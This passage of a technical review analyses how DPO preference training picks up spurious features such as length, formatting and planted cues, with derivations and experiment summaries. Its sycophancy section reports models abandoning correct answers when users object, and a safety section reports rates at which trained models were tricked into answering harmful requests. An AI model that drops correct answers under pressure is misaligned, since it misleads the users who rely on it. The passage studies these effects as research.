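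For small margins, σ(z) is close to the straight line 1/2 + z/4. The gradient of the average loss is then $-\frac{\beta}{2}\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\Sigma\tilde\theta$, and setting it to zero gives

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

The straight line is accurate to within 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1, but thorough training pushes margins beyond this range. In simulations with larger margins, Moya and colleagues found that the formula gave weights that were too small. Scaling all the weights by the same factor restored the fit in some of these simulations.

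### Two channels that can cancel

With one causal feature (c) and one spurious feature (s), the learned spurious weight is

$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\left[\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2} \;-\; \frac{\Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}\right]$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term mean spurious bias. It is positive when chosen responses have more of the spurious feature on average, even if that feature has no connection to the causal one. They call the second term correlation leakage, because weight that belongs to the causal feature leaks into the spurious one. This can happen even when the spurious feature is equally common in chosen and rejected responses. Because the leakage term has a minus sign, it lowers the spurious feature's weight if that feature tends to accompany quality, which counteracts mean bias.

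By the theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if either channel is present, meaning that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, like a line in a plane. A point chosen at random from the plane would almost never fall on the line, but a judge's labels are not chosen at random, so exceptions may still occur in practice.

For example, let β = 1, give both features a mean squared difference of 1, and let the average product of their differences be 0.5. The mean causal difference is 0.2. The learned weights then depend on the mean spurious difference:

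| Mean spurious difference | Mean-bias term | Leakage term | Spurious weight | Causal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.267 | −0.267 | 0.533 |
| 0.1 | 0.267 | −0.267 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 0.533 | −0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 |

The two channels cancel exactly when the spurious component of μ is 0.1, the value that a judge who ignores the spurious feature would produce. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with true weights $\theta^\dagger = (0.4, 0)$. For small margins, the labels then give $\mu \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\Sigma\theta^\dagger$, which is (0.2, 0.1). Chosen responses have more of the spurious feature only because they have more of the causal one. Putting this μ into the formula gives $\tilde\theta = \theta^\dagger$ for any invertible Σ.

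The result does not depend on the small-margin approximation either. A policy with the judge's weights matches every reward margin, so it minimises the DPO loss. The exceptional set therefore contains the textbook case, in which the judge gives weight only to causal features and the policy can represent those features.

In general, DPO gives the spurious feature zero weight when $\mu_s = \Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\mu_c$. The right-hand side is the mean spurious difference that a linear regression on the causal features would predict, which is 0.1 in the example. When the actual difference is 0.2, the spurious feature predicts the label better than its link with quality can explain, and DPO gives it as much weight as the causal feature. When the actual difference is 0, DPO penalises it.

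A lower β increases the spurious feature's effect on the policy. At β = 0.1, the same averages give a spurious weight of 2.67 instead of 0.267, so one more unit of the feature multiplies a response's odds by about 14 instead of 1.3.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, reached a similar theorem for language models that recommend products. Outside events can shape the data for these models. Lockdowns, for instance, raised demand for both medical supplies and fitness equipment, so a model may wrongly link the two. They state that DPO tends to learn such a link when the outside factor is more likely to appear in preferred outputs than in rejected ones. For a feature that is either present or absent, this is the condition $\mu_s > 0$. The example with a mean difference of 0.1 meets that condition but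 still ends with no spurious weight. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), which uses the same log-linear set-up, makes the safer claim that DPO can reduce its loss by exploiting spurious correlations that predict the winner.

### How a feature comes to predict more than it should

DPO can give weight to a spurious feature because annotators prefer it. Moya and colleagues assume that changing a spurious feature leaves human preferences unchanged, but their examples of where such features come from include annotators who prefer longer answers of equal quality. Those annotators' labels depend on length as well as quality, so DPO learns to favour length too. In one of their linear simulations, the causal and spurious features are independent, and the simulated annotator scores both. Another simulation has no annotator and draws the feature differences from a distribution with a nonzero mean.

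In a third simulation, the closest to the textbook case, the features were correlated and the annotator used only the causal ones. The spurious weights overshot early in training and then drifted down. The numerical example behaves similarly. The first gradient step is proportional to μ = (0.2, 0.1), so it moves the spurious weight half as far as the causal one. As the causal weight grows, it accounts for more of the labels, and the spurious weight falls back. With small gradient steps, the spurious weight peaks at 0.077, when the causal weight has reached 0.246. If training stops there, the policy keeps a preference for the spurious feature that the judge does not have.

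Penalising large weights has a similar effect, because it also keeps the solution closer to the direction of μ. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied this trade-off for linear regression with a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The penalty strength that gives the lowest test loss on data from the training distribution lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases the learned spurious correlation. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out pairs may therefore choose a value that leaves weight on the spurious feature.

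Even if the labels perfectly match how good each response is, DPO can also give weight to how good it looks, depending on the data. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, claims that it will. If the differences in the two scores follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero before labelling, the linearised weight on looks is again zero. But suppose half of the chosen responses lead by 1 on both quality and looks, while the other half lead by 3 on quality and 0 on looks. Quality alone explains every label, but adding weight to looks still widens the margin on the first half and doesn't narrow it on the second. Both weights keep growing, and with long training their ratio approaches 1. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) gives related examples for classifiers that maximise the margin between two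 classes.

In other datasets, the pairs never vary the spurious feature separately from a causal one. An appendix by Moya and colleagues describes a toy problem with five items, in which any two items that differ in one of these features also differ in the other. The causal feature has a true weight of 0.1. Both features produce identical gradients, so training from zero would give each a weight of 0.05. Another causal feature has a true weight of 0.05. If the spurious feature later reverses its sign, the item with a true value of 0.1 gets a score of 0, and a policy that always picks the highest score chooses the item worth 0.05 instead. This is a failure of coverage, since one comparison that varied the spurious feature separately from the first causal feature would distinguish the two.

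### Why more pairs from the same source do not help

Call the distribution of training pairs P and the distribution of pairs at deployment Q. Let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that a policy's margins assign to the correct labels under Q. Training on n pairs produces $\hat\theta$, unlimited pairs from P would produce $\theta_{\text{train}}$, and the best weights for deployment are $\theta_Q^*$. The shortfall at deployment splits into two parts:

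$$J_Q(\theta_Q^*) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q^*) - J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift term}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}}) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation term}}$$

The estimation term comes from having a finite sample. In the bound that Moya and colleagues prove, it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a small remainder due to regularisation. The shift term does not depend on $n$. More pairs from P only bring the policy closer to $\theta_{\text{train}}$, including its spurious weights. Moya and colleagues call the shift term irreducible, but this is true only when the added data also comes from P. Adding pairs in which the features are related differently would change P and therefore $\theta_{\text{train}}$.

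A spurious weight does no damage by this measure if the feature remains as good a guide at deployment as it was in training. When the causal averages stay the same, the change in the objective from P to Q is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s^\top\big(\mu_s^{(Q)} - \mu_s^{(P)}\big)$$

This is zero if the mean spurious difference does not change, and positive if the feature becomes more common among better responses. The average reward margins in the numerical example show the trade-off:

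| Spurious feature at deployment | Mean spurious difference | Margin with weights (0.267, 0.267) | Margin with weights (0.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.2 | 0.107 | 0.080 |
| No longer favours the better response | 0 | 0.053 | 0.080 |
| Favours the worse response | −0.2 | 0 | 0.080 |

The spurious weight raises the margin as long as the training pattern holds, but when the pattern reverses, the policy's scores no longer separate better responses from worse ones on average. Zhao and colleagues derive a bound for recommendation models that combines the same two factors, multiplying the size of the spurious weight by the mismatch between the feature's training and test distributions.

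Moya and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by training linear models on between 200 and 50,000 pairs. With more data, accuracy rose slightly on pairs from the training source but levelled off just below chance when the spurious features changed sign. Their listed settings draw the labels from the causal features alone and set the spurious correlation at 0.75. With enough data, however, a model would learn to ignore spurious features that were correlated with the labels only through the causal ones, so the spurious features must have carried extra information about the labels. The appendix refers readers to the released code for the details.

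### Tests on a neural network and a language model

For a nonlinear test, Moya and colleagues gave each simulated response a hidden quality score and derived the inputs from it. Ten causal inputs were noisy readings of the score, with noise as large as the score's spread. Ten spurious inputs had a correlation of 0.9 with the score. A further shortcut input was about six times the score, with noise of 0.15. Averaging the ten causal readings gives an error of about 0.32 if their noise is independent, while the shortcut's error on the same scale is about 0.025. A fixed random network then scrambled all the inputs, which hid each input's type from the model being trained.

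The shortcut was therefore the best available guide to quality in training, and the trained network relied on it. The network's accuracy was about 0.7 higher on pairs where the spurious features favoured the better response than on pairs where they favoured the worse one. With the correlation reversed, accuracy was about 0.25. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help. The network was trained with DPO's logistic loss to score feature vectors and generated no text.

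The language-model test asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, to pick the better of two hotels for a traveller whose needs were described in the prompt. True quality depended on price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities. Seven other attributes, including street number, building age and lobby size, had no effect on quality, but in training they were set from the hotel's quality score with a strength of 0.99. A model could therefore learn to favour new buildings with large lobbies instead of learning how to weigh price against distance for each traveller.

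They trained the model with DPO on 5,000 pairs for one pass, at β = 0.1, and tested it on 2,000 pairs of each kind:

| Relation between spurious attributes and quality | Accuracy of ordinary DPO |
|---|---|
| As in training | 92.25% |
| Removed | 74.00% |
| Reversed | 64.20% |

In a repeat with five training runs, accuracy on the reversed pairs averaged 64.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, so the drop of 28 points is far larger than the variation between runs. Copies of the model trained with added ties (pairs of near-equal quality with random labels) did better on both altered tests, so the drop is not due to missing information either.

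Still, 64% is above chance, so the model had learned something about price, distance and the rest. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes a worse outcome for a network learning a simple nonlinear rule, where the spurious feature competes with the true signal during training and eventually suppresses it. The spurious feature inevitably dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible. The hotel correlation was close to that limit, and few features of ordinary text will track quality so closely. These drops therefore demonstrate the effect better than they estimate its size in real preference data.

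### What off-policy data can add

The theory applies to responses from any source. A batch of pairs sampled from the current policy also has a μ and a Σ, and DPO will give weight to a spurious feature that predicts the batch's labels too well. The same equations describe the reward model in RLHF if β is 1 and the reference weights are zero. The experiments do not compare off-policy with on-policy data. In the hotel task, the model could always give either answer, so stale feedback did not contribute to the result.

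Off-policy data can make the problem worse in two ways. First, the responses contain artefacts of the models that wrote them, such as the strongest model's use of bullet points. These artefacts may predict the label better than any signal of correctness the policy can compute, much as the shortcut did in the neural-network test. According to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), spurious features are more likely to emerge when only a few pairs of models wrote the data. When the current policy writes both responses, there is no difference between authors that could predict the label.

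The other is that a fixed dataset cannot correct the policy as it changes. Suppose that longer answers in the dataset tend to be more thorough, and that DPO has given length a weight of 0.267. As the policy writes longer answers, the extra length may become padding that is no longer correlated with quality. If a judge who ignores length then labelled fresh pairs, the mean difference in length and its correlation with quality would both be zero. The gradient for the length weight would reduce to $\frac{\beta^2}{4}\Sigma_{ss}\tilde\theta_s$, and each training step would shrink that weight towards zero. The old pairs still have the same μ and Σ, so training on them keeps the weight at 0.267.

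Fresh pairs provide this correction only if the policy's answers still vary in length. If all answers are equally padded, the two answers in each pair have the same length, so the gradient for length is zero. The judge must also be indifferent to length, because a judge that prefers long answers would keep rewarding them in every new batch.

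## Which spurious features do fixed preference datasets carry, and how strongly are they learned?

Some preference datasets are built without a judge. A large model writes every chosen response, and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one. According to the delta learning hypothesis, such pairs can teach a policy about as much as judged pairs do, because the larger model's responses are usually better. But the label depends only on which model wrote the response, so any habit that distinguishes the two models helps predict it. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci et al.) derives a formula for how much such a habit helps.

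### How well a model's habits predict the label

Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's responses that have it and $p_r$ the share of the rejected model's. Now imagine a classifier that sees only this feature. It picks the response with bullet points, and it guesses if both responses have them or neither does. Its accuracy is

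$$\text{Acc} = p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p_c - p_r)$$

If the rejected model uses more bullet points, the classifier can pick the response without them, so in general the accuracy is ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|.

Suppose 90% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones have bullet points. The classifier is right on the 63% of pairs where only the chosen response has them and wrong on the 3% where only the rejected one does. It guesses on the other 34% and gets half right, so its overall accuracy is 80%. Adding more pairs from the same two models would not change this accuracy.

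The formula doesn't require the two models to write independently, although Curci and colleagues assume that they do. The share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, minus the share in which only the rejected one does, always equals $p_c - p_r$. The formula therefore also works for judged datasets, with $p_c$ and $p_r$ as the feature's rates among chosen and rejected responses.

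An average over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut. If the chosen model uses bullet points more often in maths answers (0.9 against 0.3) and less often in coding answers (0.3 against 0.9), the overall rates are equal and the formula gives 50%. Within each subject it still gives 80%, and a policy can identify the subject from the prompt.

Pooling many generators weakens the shortcut because the gap between the two rates varies from pair to pair, and only its average matters. If half the pairs have a gap of 0.6 and the other half a gap of −0.4, the average is 0.1 and the accuracy falls to 55%. The shortcut disappears if the judge scores only quality and quality is unrelated to the feature across the pool, but it remains if the judge favours bullet points or if stronger models tend to use more of them. Pooling also has to happen within each subject. If one model wrote all the chosen maths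 answers and another all the chosen coding answers, each subject would still have its own shortcut, even though the dataset contained several generators.

### Datasets written by two models

To test this, Curci and colleagues started with a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. In that dataset, a language model had judged responses from many models. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from five pairs of models, always labelling the larger model's response as chosen.

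| Source of responses (chosen / rejected) | Median difference in characters | Pairs in which the chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B / Gemma2-9B | 723 | 86.96% |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-0.6B | 510 | 81.66% |
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-0.6B | 524 | 81.49% |
| Original mix | 64 | 55.25% |
| OLMo2-7B / OLMo2-1B | 0 | 47.72% |
| OLMo2-32B / OLMo2-1B | −8 | 43.84% |

In the Qwen and Gemma data, a rule that always picks the longer response would get more than 80% of the labels right. The OLMo 2 models write responses of similar length but differ in style. Curci and colleagues described answers to school maths problems by eleven formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and the markers that set off a final answer, and trained a linear classifier on these alone. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one, was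 83% for an OLMo 2 pair with little length bias and 100% for a model pair picked to show how extreme the problem can get.

During DPO training, policies also fitted the single-pair data more easily. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, was about 27% higher than on the original mix. This could have an innocent explanation, since a 32-billion-parameter model may beat a 0.6-billion one by a wider margin than the judge saw in the original pairs, which would make quality easier to detect. But a policy that had learned more about quality should then have done better on benchmarks, and it did worse. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained an average of 4.80 points on four benchmarks from the original data and lost 0.14 from single-pair data. The table adds four other policies, tested on seven benchmarks, and two attempts at pooling without a judge:

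| Policy | Original mix, with judge | Average single pair | Seven generators | Nine generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | | |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

The column for seven generators comes closest to changing diversity alone, because those generators had already written responses for the single-pair datasets. Its gains are at most 0.4 points. For the nine generators, Curci and colleagues brought in other models and ranked them by benchmark scores. Three of the four policies improved, but none did as well as on the original mix, which also benefited from a judge.

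These results are indirect evidence that shortcuts cause the damage. Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain, which they considered impractical on such a varied dataset. Changing the generators also changed response quality. The original and regenerated responses were both off-policy, so the researchers compared two ways of making off-policy data.

### Planting a feature on purpose

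In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted spurious features in the training data, so they knew exactly which one the policy might learn. They used nine combinations of task and feature. In some, the affected chosen responses contained an irrelevant word or date that the rejected ones lacked. In others, the correct answers covered an unnaturally narrow range, such as the numbers 1 to 5. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training pairs.

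They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, DPO, and KTO, a related method that learns from individual responses marked good or bad. They then measured accuracy on a wider range of questions. The table gives the average over the three model sizes, in per cent, at 10% and then 90% contamination:

| Task and planted pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
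|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Maths, irrelevant words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Questions on a document, irrelevant words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a document, dates | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a document, answers late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
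| Questions on a document, chosen response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

The two remaining tasks combined a constraint with a special word at the end of every sentence. On these tasks, supervised fine-tuning scored zero and DPO scored between 4% and 13%.

DPO did much better than supervised fine-tuning in maths and mostly worse on questions about documents. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that preference methods may be more vulnerable to surface cues in the document tasks, but their results only weakly support this. DPO's accuracy on those tasks was already low at 10% contamination and fell by at most 2.5 points as contamination rose to 90%. Supervised fine-tuning lost 36 points when most of the chosen responses were "no answer".

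DPO may have been stable partly because it changed the models very little. At 10% contamination, its accuracy on document questions was between 30.5% and 31.1% for all four patterns. DPO made one pass through the data, while supervised fine-tuning made three with a learning rate almost seven times as high. Scores for the untuned models would settle this, but the results don't include them. The results also don't show how often the trained models' answers contained the planted words, which would measure reliance more directly.

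The damage from a planted feature is easier to see when the test data reverse it. *Selective Tie Learning* describes an experiment with real safety data, in which the safe response was always the chosen one and usually contained more copies of an added emoji. At test time, the unsafe response usually had more. Even with 500 randomly chosen ties added to weaken the reliance on emojis, a small Llama model picked the safe response only 59.3% of the time. With a better choice of 500 ties, it reached 68.4%, so some of the errors must have come from the emojis rather than from the difficulty of judging safety.

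### Length

Researchers have measured length more thoroughly than any other natural feature. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data and on TL;DR. Chosen responses were only 5% longer than rejected ones in the Anthropic data and 8% longer in TL;DR, yet the trained policies wrote responses about twice as long as those in the datasets. Most of the increase came early in training, and on the Anthropic data the policy's answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass. A lower β led to longer answers.

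Park and colleagues also checked how the implicit reward depended on length. It had little or no relation to length on the dataset's responses, but length explained between 30% and 46% of its variance on the policy's responses, so held-out pairs would not have revealed this dependence.

But the 30% to 46% overstates how much the policy had come to value length, because part of the relation is built into the implicit reward. For responses that the policy itself writes, the average log-ratio is a sum of KL divergences, one for each token:

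$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big]\right]$$

No term in the sum can be negative, so longer responses tend to collect more implicit reward even if training has given the policy no preference for length. This doesn't hold for responses from other writers, whose tokens may have become less probable. The doubling in length is therefore better evidence than the correlation.

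Length gaps are common in later datasets too. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that chosen responses were longer on average in all four collections they examined. The gap was 13% in binarised UltraFeedback, about 20% in votes by users of the Chatbot Arena website, and 36% in GPT-4's judgements for the AlpacaEval benchmark.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that longer answers come partly from the DPO loss, which is itself sensitive to length, as well as from the dataset. The implicit reward sums a log-ratio for every token, so a longer response has more terms through which training can change the margin. A modified loss that reduces this sensitivity made outputs 10% to 40% shorter and improved performance.

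Length doesn't explain all the harm from single-pair data either. Curci and colleagues used a loss that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens, and single pairs still did badly. For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the Qwen pairs had a large length gap and raised the average score by 0.46 and 0.67 points, while the OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length gap and lowered it by 0.44 and 0.88 points.

### Formatting

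To measure formatting preferences, Zhang and colleagues collected responses that contained a pattern such as bold text and made a copy of each with the pattern removed. They made 200 such pairs for each of six patterns. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the pattern 76% to 90% of the time, depending on the pattern.

Zephyr-β was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labelled, but its implicit reward favoured only two of the six patterns, exclamation marks (72%) and links (58%). It was neutral on lists and disfavoured bold text (37.5%), emojis (26.5%) and an affirmative tone (21%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback is less biased because GPT-4 had to score qualities such as truthfulness separately instead of giving an overall impression.

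Chosen and rejected responses in the dataset differ very little in formatting. Links appear in 3.2% of chosen responses and 2.3% of rejected ones, so by the generator-bias formula they predict the label with 50.4% accuracy. Exclamation marks are slightly less common in chosen responses (22.5% against 24.0%), so the overall gap can't explain why Zephyr favours them.

Formatting bias can also grow when the policy writes both responses. Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each of 59,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model ranked the answers, and the best and worst for each prompt became a fixed training pair. They did this with each of four reward models, three of them deliberately biased towards bold text, lists or both. All four DPO-trained policies used more bold text and lists than the starting model, including the one trained with the unmodified reward model.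 That reward model's training data contained no bold text or lists, but it still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time.

### Sycophancy

A policy can also learn a behaviour that no training pair shows. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 objections, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo-3-7B abandoned its answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

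In about half of this model's DPO data, the chosen responses all come from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger Qwen model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on this half alone produced a model that gave in at a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and responses, so the direction of the labels must have caused the difference.

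Yet the data contains almost no examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the full dataset is conversations with more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and in those the user was usually asking for a reasonable update. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method had linked to sycophancy made little difference.

Bayes' rule shows what DPO can learn from such pairs. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models give to a response. If each model wrote one of two responses, the probability that the chosen model wrote $y_1$ is

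$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\log(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. With unlimited data and a fully flexible policy, DPO would therefore multiply the reference policy's probabilities by $(p_C/p_R)^{1/\beta}$. Every difference between the two models contributes to this ratio, including how they respond to objections.

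Blank and colleagues used the log ratio of two models' sycophancy rates to predict the sycophancy rate of a policy trained on those models' responses. The log ratio explained 76% of the variance across 15 model pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, which fits the idea that the policy learns from the contrast between the models.

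The judged half of the OLMo 3 data, with responses from a larger pool of 23 models, had a weaker effect and also produced less than half of the increase. The official DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B, another open model, used judged responses from a pool that included the policy's own and slightly lowered sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with responses from the two Qwen models, the sycophancy rate more than doubled.

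DPO's contribution to a finished model's sycophancy depends on the test. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also tracked OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 through training. On a test of "regressive" sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer, DPO raised OLMo 3's rate by only 3.3 points and lowered Tülu 3's. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, DPO added 7.2 points for Tülu 3 but only 2.2 for OLMo 3, where supervised fine-tuning added 8.0 and the reinforcement learning after DPO added 11.7. These results weaken the claim that DPO is the main source of sycophancy, but the label-swapping experiment still shows that DPO can raise or lower the rate substantially.

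### Off-policy and on-policy pairs with the same prompts and judge

The most direct comparison would keep the prompts and the judge fixed, change only whether the responses come from the policy being trained, and measure how much the trained policy relies on a specific spurious feature. No published study seems to have done this, but several experiments meet some of these conditions.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models on answers to the same 10,000 safety prompts, varying where the answers came from. In one version, the policy wrote all the answers and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In another, the same reward model picked from answers by eleven models. They then tried to trick each trained model into answering 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4o judging the results. Llama-3.1-8B gave a fully harmful answer to 16% of the requests after training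 on its own answers and to 30% after training on the mixed pool. The figure was 56% when GPT-4o's answers were used as chosen and the policy's own as rejected, without a reward model to choose between them. All six models had the lowest rate after training on their own answers, though some of the differences were only two or three requests.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to superficial cues. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, a linear classifier separated them almost perfectly from the rejected ones, and the DPO loss fell close to zero within a few steps. But they could not identify the cue by removing differences between the two sets of answers. The harmful-answer rate was 51% with data that paired human-preferred answers with the policy's own. It was 49% after they matched average length, 60% after they cleaned up the formatting, and 53% after they matched relevance. The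 safety ranking also depends on the measure, since by a cruder keyword test the mixed pool was at least as safe as the policy's own answers for all six models.

The experiment with GPT-4o's answers resembles a common recipe in which only the rejected response is on-policy. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) used this recipe to help a model recall facts from new documents, with a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style, so DPO penalised correct answers for their wording. It did not improve accuracy. Accuracy rose when Yamamoto and Kawahara reversed the labels on the correct answers and weighted them to cancel the signal from style. This suggests that relying on style had hurt accuracy, although the change also stopped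 DPO from penalising correct answers, which may also have helped.

Zhang and colleagues measured two specific features, bold text and lists, using the same biased reward model to judge answers in both an offline and an online run. The offline run used 60,000 prompts, with answers sampled from the starting policy. The online run split the same prompts into three batches and sampled fresh answers from the current policy for each. The online policy ended up producing considerably more bold text and lists than the offline policy. After its first batch of 20,000 prompts, it was already about as biased as the offline policy was after all 60,000.

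In this experiment, fresher data made the policy rely more on spurious features, because each new batch gave it another chance to exploit the judge's biases. The comparison is partly confounded, since the online run also reset the reference policy after every batch, which let the policy move further from its starting point. The offline answers also came from the starting policy, so the result covers the gradual shift during training but not the spurious features of answers from other models.

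## How soon does DPO overfit a fixed dataset, and how much quality is lost?

A policy that picks up formatting habits from fresh data can still write better answers overall. Guo and colleagues found that training on fresh data gave much better overall quality than training on a fixed dataset, and that the policy trained on the fixed dataset eventually got worse. Later studies found the same decline in newer models, though a well-tuned run may lose almost nothing.

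### Online against offline DPO

In most of the experiments, Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, the extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2, after supervised fine-tuning. Offline DPO used the existing human comparisons in TL;DR and in Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data. Online DPO used only the prompts from those datasets, and PaLM 2-L, a much larger model, judged the policy's fresh responses at each step. Guo and colleagues had it score each pair in both orders and averaged the scores to cancel any preference for the first or second position. To evaluate the trained policies, they used Gemini Pro to compare their responses with the starting model's. Gemini Pro agreed with human labels on about 70% of pairs, roughly as often as PaLM 2-L did.

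On TL;DR, offline DPO's win rate fell around step 3,500 while online DPO's kept rising, but online DPO took the lead only after step 4,000. At 128 pairs per step, offline DPO had processed 448,000 pairs by step 3,500. That is nearly five passes through the data if the dataset was the version with about 92,000 comparisons.

Human raters then compared the online and offline policies directly and scored their responses from 1 to 5:

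| Task and method | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Online score | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| TL;DR, IPO | 64.81% | 31.48% | 3.71% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| TL;DR, SLiC | 71.43% | 26.98% | 1.59% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

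For the DPO rows, the raters saw each policy's best checkpoint, which the researchers had chosen by inspection and by win rate on a development set. The gap therefore measures how much better online DPO was than offline DPO when both were at their best, not how far offline DPO fell after its peak.

The raters also compared four policies on TL;DR. They preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, and called the rest ties. RLAIF is RLHF with labels from a language model, here PaLM 2-L, instead of from humans.

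### What else differed between online and offline DPO

Online DPO had fresher responses, but it also learned from PaLM 2-L's labels, while offline DPO learned from human ones. Better or more consistent labels could therefore explain some of the gap. Online DPO also received more feedback. By step 3,500 it had learned from 448,000 separate judgements, while offline DPO had seen the same pairs repeatedly.

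RLHF used the same human comparisons as offline DPO to train its reward model, but trained its policy on the policy's own fresh responses. Its average score was 3.38, no better than offline DPO's 3.46. Fresh responses scored by a frozen reward model therefore gave no advantage on their own, although RLHF and DPO also use different training algorithms.

RLAIF and online DPO both relied on PaLM 2-L, yet online DPO did far better, so labels from PaLM 2-L were not enough either. RLAIF again used a frozen reward model and a different algorithm. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with RLAIF's reward model as the judge. The resulting policy beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy that PaLM 2-L judged directly. They suggest that the frozen reward model may have become less accurate as the policy changed, but it may instead have reproduced PaLM 2-L's judgements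 poorly from the start.

None of these runs isolates freshness. That would take offline DPO on the same fixed pairs with new labels from PaLM 2-L.

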